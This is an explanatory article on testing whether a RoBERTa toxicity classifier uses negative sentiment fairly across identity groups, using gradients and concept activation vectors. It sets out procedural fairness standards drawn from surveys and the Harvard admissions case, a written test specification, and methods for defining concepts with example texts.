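# Testing whether a text classifier uses a human concept fairly, with concept-based explanations

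## Text classifiers, concepts and the question being asked

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts texts into categories. Examples include spam filters and the tools websites use to find abusive comments. Developers usually collect texts that people have labelled and let an algorithm adjust a model until its answers match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this procedure supervised machine learning in *Speech and Language Processing*. The finished model may contain a hundred million numbers that no person chose, so its developers can count its mistakes without knowing which features of a text determine its answers.

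People usually ask what a model relies on in ordinary words, such as whether it reacts to negative sentiment or to swearing. A concept is a property of text, such as negative sentiment, that a person can name and illustrate with examples. A concept-based explanation describes a model's output in terms of concepts. Some researchers use the word "concept" more broadly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include any unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to the next, even if humans have no word for it. A fairness test needs the narrower sense, since nobody can set a standard for the use of something they cannot name. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) were the first to use concept-based explanations to test whether a text classifier uses a concept fairly. They examined the use of sentiment in detecting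 toxic language.

### Why sentiment is only a clue

Negative sentiment is connected with abuse but isn't a reliable sign of it. Designers of toxicity detectors have often used it as a feature, and it is strongly associated with toxic language when it targets a demographic group. However, Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "Muslims are grieving", which has negative sentiment but abuses nobody. Another of their examples, "You are so smart for a woman", is an insult even though it contains a positive word.

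A concept is sufficient for a label if every text that contains it deserves the label, and necessary if every text that deserves the label contains it. Negative sentiment is not sufficient for toxicity, as "Muslims are grieving" shows, nor is it necessary, as the remark about the smart woman shows. It is evidence of toxicity that the rest of the sentence can outweigh.

The same terms apply to the inside of a model. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. The conditions a model uses to detect toxicity can differ from the real ones. For example, a model may treat negative sentiment as sufficient for toxicity when it is not, and will then flag comments from people in mourning.

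Whether a sentence is "negative" depends on how sentiment is defined. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the orientation a writer expresses toward some object. By that definition, "Muslims are grieving" is hardly negative, because its writer expresses no hostility to Muslims. Nejadgholi and colleagues instead judge a sentence by how pleasant or unpleasant its words are.

### From a sentence to a probability

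The simplest classifiers work on features that a person has picked. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's worked examples the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. Two of the six features are the number of positive words in the review, which is three, and the number of negative words, which is two. Each positive word has a weight of 2.5 and each negative word a weight of −5.0. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and arrives at 0.833. This total is the logit. It can be any number at all, so a function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

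*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *z* is the logit and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the label. A logit of 0.833 becomes a probability of 0.70, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, the usual threshold for assigning the label. The inverse is *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds.

In this model, negative wording has a weight of −5.0 per word, which anyone can look up. Modern classifiers have no such weight because they learn their own features.

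Most of these classifiers are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given "Muslims are grieving", a transformer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from the other tokens into each token's vector, a small network transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's previous vector. After a few layers, the vector for "grieving" can reflect who is grieving. BERT, the main example in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), has 12 such layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Its successor, RoBERTa, has the same dimensions in its base size and differs mainly in its training.

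Both models put a special marker in front of every text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector takes in information from the whole text as it passes through the layers. The final vector is the text's representation at the last layer, and classifiers commonly use it as a summary of the text.

Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the algorithm picks some of the tokens in ordinary, unlabelled text (15% in BERT), hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the original tokens. In fine-tuning, developers add a small classifier, called the head, on top of the model and continue training on labelled examples. The head turns the model's representation into one logit per label.

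Nejadgholi and colleagues give an example from the toxicity model they studied. The model gives "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raises the probability to 0.56, which is a change from about −4.6 to about 0.24 on the logit scale. Adding "They are wonderful." instead leaves the probability at 0.01.

### What a gradient measures

In the film-review model, a feature's weight fully determines its effect. One more negative word lowers the logit by 5.0, whatever else the review contains. RoBERTa's usual head has an extra nonlinear layer, so the effect of a change depends on the original text.

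The gradient deals with this by describing how the logit changes near one text. It is a list of 768 slopes, one for each number in the representation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. We can get the slope in any other direction by multiplying the gradient and that direction entry by entry and adding the products. If a representation had only two numbers and the gradient were (2, −1), the slope in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a tiny step in that direction would raise the logit by 0.4 times the length of the step. Concept-based methods like those Nejadgholi and colleagues used look for a direction that represents a concept, such as negative sentiment, and then calculate the slope along it.

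The slope is measured on the logit because the same change in the logit can change the probability by different amounts. The sigmoid, which converts the logit to a probability, is almost flat where the probability is near 0 or 1. Adding 0.1 to the logit raises a probability of 0.56 by about 0.025, but raises a probability of 0.01 by only about 0.001.

### The toxicity model and its data

In 2017, users of Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, found that it gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, an article by the content-moderation company Unitary, attributes this to skewed data in which comments with identity terms were more often toxic, so the models learned the association. Jigsaw responded with a large new dataset and a public competition.

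The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Its operators released the archive when they shut the plugin down, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. The training portion holds 1,804,874 comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw had crowd workers label the comments. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Usually up to ten people rated a comment, and its label is the share of them who found it toxic. For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked which identity groups the text referred to.

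These labels contain the pattern that caused the trouble in 2017. Overall, 8.00% of comments were toxic, compared with 13.68% of those that mentioned women, 15.03% of those that mentioned men, and 28.38% of those that mentioned homosexual people. A model that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity has therefore learned a real correlation in the training data, but it will be wrong about most comments that mention gay people.

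Unitary trained a RoBERTa classifier on this dataset and published it as *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. The classifier has a general toxicity label and six subtypes: severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexual explicit. Each label has its own logit, so one comment can receive several labels. Nejadgholi and colleagues left out severe toxicity, for which only eight training comments had a value above 0.5.

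The "unbiased" in the name refers to the way Unitary trained the model. It had to predict both whether a comment was toxic and which of nine identity groups it mentioned, and the toxicity of comments with identity labels counted more in training. The competition's score combined how reliably a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones overall with how reliably it does so when a comment mentions a particular group. The model scored about 0.94 out of 1, and the competition's best entry, which combined several models, scored 0.947. Unitary had therefore already worked to reduce outcome bias, meaning differences between groups in a model's decisions or errors. Nejadgholi and colleagues chose the model partly because any unfairness in how it reaches its decisions would have remained despite that work.

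The model is small and several years old, but people still downloaded it from Hugging Face about 75,000 times a month in mid-2026. Anyone can compute its gradients, which outsiders cannot do with a model available only through a web service. Unitary warns that the Hugging Face copy gives different results from the one in its own software library, Detoxify, so someone repeating a published test has to check which copy the researchers used.

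### Why word scores do not settle it

The most common way to explain a classifier's decision is to score each word by how much it contributed. In an example from Unitary, Detoxify rates "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as toxic with 99.70%, but with only 0.05% when "stupid" is removed, so that word clearly determined the rating. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, apply the same idea more carefully by testing many variants of the input to estimate how much each part contributed.

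The result is a local explanation, which concerns a single input. *PLEX* (2025), a paper on explaining text classifiers, distinguishes this from a global explanation, which describes the model's overall behaviour. Whether a model uses negative sentiment fairly is a global question, and the score of "stupid" in a sentence about an essay does little to answer it.

Part of the difficulty is that sentiment is not one of the model's inputs. LIME and SHAP distribute credit over a model's inputs, and RoBERTa's inputs are tokens. "Stupid" is negative, fairly crude and a common insult, and its score does not show which of these properties the model reacted to. In "You are so smart for a woman", no word is offensive by itself. The insult comes from combining "smart" with "for a woman", and a tool that must divide the credit among individual words cannot represent that combination.

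One could still score the words in thousands of texts and average the scores of the negative words. This would give some evidence about sentiment, but the average would also reflect everything else that negative words have in common. Nejadgholi and colleagues regard it as an open question how to identify systematic biases from local explanations. The scores may also be unreliable, since Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods barely respond to changes in the model's parameters.

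There is one direct comparison of the two kinds of explanation, though it used images. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a cab with the word "cab" below it. One model relied on the photograph and another on the caption, and 50 people had to tell which model was which. Using maps of the important pixels, 52% got it right, which is about chance, while almost everyone did using concept scores. The experimenters had named the two concepts in advance, which is the situation that suits concept scores best. A fairness test also starts from a concept that somebody has already picked.

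### Encoded, used, used fairly

A question about sentiment in a classifier can mean three things. The first is whether the classifier's representation of a text contains information about the text's sentiment. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict the sentiment from the representation. If the probe does well, the information is there. According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), people take such success as a sign that the information is readable or easy to extract.

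A probe may find sentiment in the toxicity classifier's representation even if the classifier does not use it. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to guess missing words, and sentiment helps with that, so the information may be left over from pretraining. Suppose a representation had two numbers, one that tracked sentiment and one that tracked swearing, and the head multiplied the second by 3 and ignored the first. A probe would read off the sentiment perfectly, yet the slope of the logit along the sentiment number would be zero. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, make the general point that a probe is trained independently of the model, so what it detects may be only a correlation. One way to check is to delete the information and test the model again. According to *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the model did not need the information if it does its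 task just as well afterwards, but a drop in performance does not prove that the information was important.

The second question is whether the model uses the concept. The gradient is better suited to answering this than the probe because it comes from the same head that produces the toxicity logit, but researchers disagree about how much it proves. Nejadgholi and colleagues hold that their method determines whether the model uses the encoded information as an important signal for a class. Barez and colleagues place such methods among those that generally give no causal evidence unless someone also intervenes on the model. The gradient does describe how the logit would respond to a small change along the concept direction. But that change is hypothetical, and the direction may carry more than the intended concept, so the more cautious reading seems right until someone has changed actual texts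 or representations and measured the effect on the output.

A classifier's sensitivity to a concept may also differ between groups, which raises the question of fairness. Suppose the toxicity logit rises along the direction of negative sentiment for texts about people in general. It may rise more steeply for texts about Muslims, so that "Muslims are grieving" scores as more toxic than "Farmers are grieving". It may hardly rise at all for texts about some other group, whose members then get less protection from abuse. Comparing the slopes would reveal such differences. To judge whether they are unfair, someone must first decide how much negative sentiment should count, for which labels, and whether the answer may depend on the group.

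## Deciding what counts as fair use of a concept

A tester has to decide how much a concept should count before seeing any scores. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe their method as a tool for revealing flaws "where prior knowledge about expected sensitivities is available". They tested six labels with five levels of sentiment and nine subjects (seven identity groups, "these people" and "these things"), which gives 270 average scores. A tester who looks at 270 scores before deciding what would be unfair can nearly always find a pattern to object to, or a reason to consider a troubling pattern harmless.

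El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested whether a change in training would make a classifier of human-rights cases fairer. Before running any experiments, they decided that the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions would have to shrink by at least 0.05 to count as a meaningful improvement. The gap did not shrink, and because they had set the threshold in advance, they could not present a smaller change as a success.

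Their threshold is a standard of outcome fairness, which compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. Procedural fairness depends instead on which information the model uses to make decisions and how much weight it gives that information for each group. Testing how a classifier uses a concept requires a procedural standard, and researchers have proposed several that can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

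### Information that should not count at all

The simplest standard is to ban certain information, however useful it is. To learn what people would ban, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), asked 100 American crowd workers about nine features that a court might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The features came from public data on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates this risk. The workers judged each feature with no further information, assuming it made the estimate more accurate, and assuming it made black people more likely than white people to get a high-risk assessment. For five of the nine features, the table gives the share of workers who called the feature fair in each case.

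| Feature | No further information | If more accurate | If it raises black people's assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Number of juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Even for race the ban was not absolute, since the share who accepted it doubled when it improved accuracy.

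The researchers then defined the process fairness of a whole classifier as the share of people who accept every feature it uses. This share can't exceed the share who accept its least popular feature, so without further information no classifier that uses race can score above 0.21. They trained a classifier on each of the 512 subsets of the nine features. The most accurate one was right 68.06% of the time and had a process fairness of 0.12. One that used only the number of prior offences was right 63.04% of the time and scored 0.95. Guessing without any features was right 55.56% of the time.

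Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) looked into people's reasons in a larger survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked 576 Americans about ten features from the COMPAS questionnaire. Of these respondents, 196 were crowd workers and 380 came from a sample meant to match the census. Among the crowd workers, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges in a bail decision, but only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal record of family and friends, and 21% education and behaviour at school. A majority rejected five of the ten features, none of which is a group characteristic such as race.

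People in the survey also rated each feature on eight properties. Four were whether the feature is relevant, whether anyone can assess it reliably, whether it is private, and whether a person can change it by choice. The other four were causal, such as whether the feature causes the outcome or results from belonging to a protected group. A simple classifier could use a crowd worker's ratings of a feature to predict, with 88% accuracy, whether that worker would call it fair. People therefore seem to weigh the properties in much the same way and to disagree mainly about which features have them.

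The percentages concern bail and do not apply to comment moderation, but the reasons do. Negative sentiment is relevant to toxicity, and commenters choose their own words. However, the people they write about do not choose those words, and if the news about a group is mostly grim, harmless comments about that group will contain many unhappy words. This seems too weak a reason to ban the classifier from using sentiment, but it is a good reason to limit sentiment's influence.

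A tester can't remove sentiment from a sentence the way a court can delete the column for race from its data, so a ban on using a concept in a text classifier has to be expressed as an expected result. The slope along the forbidden concept should be no larger than the slope along a random concept, which comes from putting a set of unrelated texts through the same procedure.

### Equal weight and the Harvard case

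*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) criticises the survey-based definition for covering only the input features and not the logic that turns them into a prediction. A classifier might use only approved information but use it differently for different people. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore adopt a standard of equal weight, which a classifier violates if it ignores a feature, or relies on it too heavily, for some groups compared with others. Equal weight means that *s*(A) and *s*(B) are about the same for any two groups A and B, where *s*(A) is the average slope of a label's logit along the concept in texts about group A.

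Their example is the lawsuit *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. As they describe it, the plaintiffs argued that Harvard gave less weight to the academic and extracurricular achievements of Asian American applicants than to those of white applicants. They cite *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022). Arcidiacono was an expert witness for the plaintiffs, and Kinsler was a consultant to them.

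The paper's statistical argument is somewhat different. Its preferred model covers 128,422 applicants and works like the film-review classifier. On Harvard's rating scale, where 1 is the best, an academic rating of 2 instead of 3 adds 1.425 to the logit for applicants of every race. Being Asian American subtracts 0.466 for men who do not come from a disadvantaged background. Such a man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 34.69% chance if Harvard had treated him as white. Averaged over all Asian American applicants, the penalty is about one percentage point on an admission rate of about 5%.

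This is a flat penalty rather than a lower weight on achievement, so plotting the logit against achievement gives parallel lines for the two groups, one below the other. A tester who compared only the slopes would pass the model that the analogy is based on.

The same thing can happen in a toxicity classifier. The word "Muslims" might add 2 to the logit of every sentence that contains it, even if sentiment affects the logit exactly as much as it does for other groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that their model reacted to some identity terms regardless of sentiment. A test that requires equal weight should therefore also require that naming a group in a neutral sentence not raise the logit.

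The courts did not settle whether Harvard had weighed achievements unequally. In 2019 Judge Allison Burroughs found no intentional discrimination, and an appeals court agreed the following year. According to ABA Journal's *1st Circuit upholds Harvard's use of race in admissions*, Burroughs acknowledged that Asian Americans would probably be admitted at a higher rate if only academic and extracurricular ratings counted. In June 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to two, holding that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unconstitutional. That ruling is closer to banning a kind of information than to requiring that achievements be weighed equally.

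### Neither ignored nor decisive

Equal weight only compares groups, so a classifier can satisfy it while misjudging comments about every group. Suppose the toxicity logit is −6 for a calm comment and 6 for a comment with negative sentiment, whichever group the comment mentions. The model then gives every sad comment from a person in mourning a toxicity probability of 99.8%. A model that ignored sentiment completely would also satisfy equal weight.

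A standard of proportion excludes both models. Under this standard, a model may use the concept as evidence but may not decide the label from the concept alone. A model that does so treats the concept as sufficient for the label when it is not, an error called false global sufficiency.

Nejadgholi and colleagues use the sentence "They are terrible." to show how much context matters. It is toxic after "These people are immigrants." and harmless after "I don't like these computers." After "I don't like these singers.", whether it is toxic depends on the platform's definition of toxicity. The sentence should therefore move the logit towards toxicity, but the classification should depend on the rest of the comment.

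If a neutral comment has a logit of −4.6 and the threshold is 0, a negative sentence should add more than 0 but less than 4.6 to the logit. In the toxicity model, "They are terrible." slightly exceeded that limit when it followed "I saw these people." One comment is weak evidence, and some moderators would consider this one rude enough to flag. Still, testing for proportion requires deciding how much influence is too much, whereas testing for equal weight requires only a comparison.

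### Causal standards

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision about a person is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. Sahaj Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to text in 2019 as counterfactual token fairness. The tester replaces one identity term with another, for instance "Muslims" with "Christians" in "Muslims are grieving", and requires the two outputs to differ by no more than a small amount ε:

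|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original text, *x*′ is the text with the other term, and *f* can be the logit.

Suppose a classifier satisfies token fairness, so that changing a sentence's group from A to B shifts the logit by at most ε. If this holds for both neutral and negative sentences, sentiment has nearly the same effect for both groups. Take a neutral and a negative sentence about group A, and the same two sentences about group B. The effect of sentiment for each group is the difference between its two logits. Since each of A's logits is within ε of the corresponding logit for B, the two effects differ by at most 2ε. However, equal effects of sentiment don't guarantee token fairness, because a fixed penalty larger than ε on every sentence about one group would violate token fairness without changing the effect of sentiment.

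Swapping terms also has a weakness, because it can turn an ordinary sentence into a puzzling one, as when "Muslims are fasting for Ramadan" becomes "Christians are fasting for Ramadan." A model may reasonably score the two sentences differently, so the tester has to choose sentences that make equal sense for every group.

Niki Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) studied how group membership can affect a decision through other variables. They call a variable "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way we accept as legitimate, and a "proxy" if it stands in for the group and should not affect the decision. Suppose comments about one group contain more negative sentiment because the group has suffered a disaster. A higher average toxicity score for those comments is acceptable if sentiment is a resolving variable, but unfair if it is a proxy, even though the model applies the same rule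 to everyone.

The Harvard case depended on such a classification. Admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Among the applicants Arcidiacono and colleagues studied, 17.6% of Asian Americans received one of the top personal ratings, compared with 21.3% of white applicants, although Asian Americans did considerably better on the academic rating. Harvard defended the personal rating as a legitimate factor. Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that race influenced it, so they leave it out of their preferred model. When they include it, the estimated average penalty for Asian American applicants falls from 1.02 to 0.54 percentage points. The appeals court distinguished between race being correlated with the personal rating and race influencing it (quoted in The College Fix, *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans,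 appeals court rules*).

A tester who adopts a causal standard should expect similar disputes. In the 2018 survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was below 0.2 for all ten features on the two properties most closely tied to discrimination: whether group membership causes a feature and whether using the feature harms protected groups. They concluded that it would be hard to get people to accept a single causal diagram. Token fairness is easier to apply because it needs only pairs of sentences, not a causal diagram.

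### Why outcome measures cannot replace these standards

Two common outcome measures compare a model's true and false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags. Equal opportunity means that the true positive rate is the same for every group, and equalised odds means that both rates are the same for every group. In comment moderation, a group with a low true positive rate gets less protection from abuse, and a group with a high false positive rate has more harmless comments about it removed.

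Imagine a test set with 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments about each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, negative sentiment and swearing each occur in 80 of the toxic comments and 20 of the harmless ones, though not always in the same comments. Model 1 flags comments about group A if they contain negative sentiment and comments about group B if they contain swearing. Its logit is −2 without the relevant feature and 2 with it.

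Model 2 flags negative sentiment for both groups, with the same logits, but classifies different comments. Abuse of group B is now often condescending, like "You are so smart for a woman", and harmless comments about the group often report bad news. As a result, negative sentiment occurs in only 60 of the toxic comments about B and in 40 of the harmless ones.

| Model | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Effect of negative sentiment on the logit |
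|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Model 1 | B | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Model 2 | A | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Model 2 | B | 60% | 40% | 4 |

Model 1 satisfies both outcome measures, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not equal weight. Model 2 satisfies only equal weight. Outcome measures also need labelled comments, and Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that nobody can label a sentence such as "They are terrible." for toxicity without more context.

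Fair process and fair outcomes sometimes go together in real data. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues repeated the earlier survey with 200 workers per feature and added data on police stops in New York. They measured outcome unfairness as the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between white and non-white people. On both datasets, classifiers that used features most people accepted also had small gaps. The researchers attribute this to the low correlation between the accepted features and race, and warn that other datasets may differ. They also note that training a model for fair outcomes does not guarantee a fair process.

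That result concerns which features a model uses. To study how much weight it gives them, researchers can compute explanations for members of two groups and measure how much the explanations differ. El Kacemi and colleagues report that Yang and Howe found a link here too: training for fair outcomes also made the explanations more alike across groups, even though this was not a training objective. In hate-speech detection, however, Wang and colleagues found that word-based explanations could be used to detect biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairer model.

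In the experiment by El Kacemi and colleagues, a change in training made explanations worse, in all five runs, at identifying the words that suffice for a prediction, but it did not change the outcome gaps between groups. Explanations can therefore change without a change in outcome gaps, so a tester who cares about both has to measure them separately. The experiment does not test equal weight, because it measured how accurate the explanations were and not whether they matched between groups.

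### A standard for each label

For the toxicity model's "identity attack" label, negative sentiment should not always carry equal weight. "Muslims are terrible" attacks an identity group, but "These people are terrible" does not, unless the context shows who these people are. Negative sentiment should therefore count for more in the sentence about Muslims. A tester who used "these people" as the baseline for every label would wrongly fail a model that had learned this label correctly.

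Each label needs its own expectation of how sensitive the classifier should be to a concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues accept the higher sensitivity for identity attack because it follows from the definition of the class. They also expect sentiment to matter less than profanity for obscenity, violence or an intention to harm for threats, and lewdness for sexually explicit language. The classifier should still treat the named groups equally, so if negative sentiment about Muslims raises the identity attack logit, negative sentiment about disabled people should raise it as much.

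This reply keeps the standard but makes it depend on how somebody defines the labels, and almost any result can be excused if the definition is flexible enough. It also leaves open whether "Men are terrible" should count as much as "Women are terrible". Nejadgholi and colleagues did not have to decide this because all seven groups in the 2022 test are marginalised.

Public opinion may not favour strict symmetry between minority and majority groups. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, reports that respondents generally opposed using race and gender in pretrial risk assessment, but their support rose substantially when they learned that doing so could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. A platform could defend extra protection for minorities on similar grounds, but it would then have to give up equal weight and state the difference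 in weight it intends.

### A written specification

Before computing any scores for the toxicity model, the tester could write down the following. The test covers fairness towards groups that comments mention: women, gay people, trans people, Muslims, immigrants, Black people and disabled people. It does not cover fairness towards the groups that write the comments, because the method of Nejadgholi and colleagues cannot assess it. "Negative sentiment" means unpleasant wording, whether or not the writer is hostile. "No effect" means an effect no larger than a random concept's.

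| Label | Negative sentiment about "these people" | Negative sentiment about a named group | Neutral or positive sentiment about a named group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, insult | Raises the logit | Raises it about as much as for "these people" | No effect |
| Identity attack | No effect | Raises the logit about equally for all groups | No effect |
| Obscene, threat, sexual explicit | No effect | No effect | No effect |

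Five rules complete the specification:

1. Where the table predicts a rise for named groups, the smallest average slope for any group is at least four-fifths of the largest. The steps along the concept direction have the same length for every group.
2. Replacing one group with another in a neutral sentence changes the logit by no more than 0.2.
3. Adding one negative sentence to a neutral comment does not carry the toxicity logit past the threshold unless the context makes the comment abusive.
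4. The tester reports true and false positive rates for each group alongside the slopes, using labelled comments.
5. Breaking any of the first three rules, or departing from the table, counts as a failure for the label and group concerned, even if the rates in rule 4 are equal.

The four-fifths ratio comes from a rule for comparing how often different groups receive a positive decision. El Kacemi and colleagues also use this rule. A change of 0.2 in the logit moves a probability of 0.5 by about five percentage points. Both numbers are judgments, and a platform can make them stricter or looser, provided it does so before the test.

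## Defining the concept with example texts

To check a classifier against the specification, the tester has to define negative sentiment with a set of example texts. The tester then uses the classifier's representations of these texts to compute a concept activation vector (CAV), the direction that stands for the concept. The calculation does not use the concept's name. The CAV can capture anything the examples have in common, so the choice of examples determines what the test measures.

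### Why stripes are easier than sentiment

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced CAVs for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They asked, for instance, how much a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. For some concepts, they used only 30 pictures from a search engine. Pictures of striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper have little in common apart from the stripes, and anyone can see whether a picture belongs in the set.

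Nejadgholi and colleagues adopt a definition from work on images, under which a concept must be meaningful, likely to matter for the task, and definable by a coherent set of examples. The hard part for sentiment is finding texts that belong together only because of their sentiment. A search engine can look for the word "terrible" but not for negative sentiment itself. Each comment also has a topic, a style and a length, and the examples may have these in common too. A hundred angry comments from an election week, for instance, would share politicians' names as well as anger.

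### Real posts, sorted by hand

One option is to collect real posts and have people pick out those that show the concept. These posts resemble the text the classifier will be used on, but somebody has to read all the collected posts, and each one has its own topic as well as the concept.

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (April 2022), Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko used this approach. They wanted to know whether abuse detectors trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They called abuse explicit if it contained profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic. They called other abuse implicit, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

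They defined six concepts with 100 tweets each:

- random tweets
- harmless tweets with COVID keywords
- explicit anti-Asian abuse
- implicit anti-Asian abuse from a dataset called East-Asian Prejudice
- implicit anti-Asian abuse from another dataset, COVID-HATE
- general hate speech from before the pandemic

They then tested five RoBERTa classifiers, three trained on general data from before the pandemic and two on the COVID datasets. For each concept they computed the TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score, which is the share of input texts for which a tiny step along the CAV raises the logit of a chosen class, here abuse. They used 2,000 random tweets as inputs and averaged the score over 1,000 CAVs, each made from five randomly chosen examples. The concepts defined by random tweets and by harmless COVID tweets averaged 0.00 for every classifier. The table gives the other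 averages.

| Classifier's training data | Explicit anti-Asian | Implicit (East-Asian Prejudice) | Implicit (COVID-HATE) | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia comments, explicit abuse only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| COVID-HATE | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |

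The dashes mark cases where the classifier had already seen the concept's examples in training.

The general classifiers responded strongly to explicit anti-Asian abuse and not at all to the implicit posts from East-Asian Prejudice. They were also more accurate on the dataset with more explicit abuse. The Wikipedia classifier had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random abusive post above a random harmless one) of 0.74 on COVID-HATE, where 85% of the abuse is explicit, and 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, where 8% of the abuse in the annotated portion is explicit.

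The scores for implicit abuse from COVID-HATE are harder to interpret. The paper counts neither 0.19 nor 0.32 as significantly different from the random concept, but an average of 0.32 over 1,000 CAVs would differ significantly from zero in any ordinary test. The standard deviation was 0.44, so the score must have depended heavily on which five posts went into a CAV. These classifiers probably respond to some implicit abuse.

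Nejadgholi and colleagues give three possible causes of a TCAV score of zero: the concept was missing from the training data, it doesn't matter for the label, or the examples are incoherent. A concept that consistently lowers the logit also scores zero, because TCAV counts only rises in the logit.

### Topics found automatically

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that examples chosen by people may encode confirmation bias. They let an algorithm search for a few directions in the representation space that together reproduce the classifier's predictions. They call a set of concepts complete to the extent that the classifier keeps its accuracy when it has only the concept scores to work with:

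completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

On IMDB film reviews, where the classifier was about 90% accurate, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 50%, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

Nobody had named these concepts, so the researchers looked at the ten-word snippets closest to each concept's direction. Snippets for one concept contained "worst" and "awful", many for another contained "not", "too" and "even", and those for the remaining two were mostly positive. Appending five snippets from the "worst" concept to each review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while appending five from the "not" concept lowered it only to 0.364.

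The algorithm returns whatever concepts it finds, which is a problem for a fairness test. Here it split negative sentiment into blunt condemnation and milder complaint, and it is unclear which of them a specification about "negative sentiment" covers. Automatic discovery seems more useful after the test, for finding concepts the tester hadn't thought of.

### Adjectives in a short template

For the toxicity model, Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote their examples instead of collecting them. They took their words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, which Mohammad, in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, compiled from human ratings of more than 20,000 English words. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, and they put it on a scale from −1 to 1. The recipe has four steps:

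1. Take the words that occur mainly as adjectives in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and sort them by frequency.
2. Divide them by valence into five bands, with boundaries at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The bands run from very negative to very positive.
3. In each band, choose by hand the 100 most frequent adjectives that can describe people.
4. Put each adjective into the sentence "They are [word]."

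This gives 100 sentences for each of five concepts. The template adds almost no meaning of its own, and nobody has to label the sentences for toxicity. To study sentiment about a particular group, the tester replaces "They" with the group's name. The researchers also tried the full lexicon instead of the selected adjectives and got similar results.

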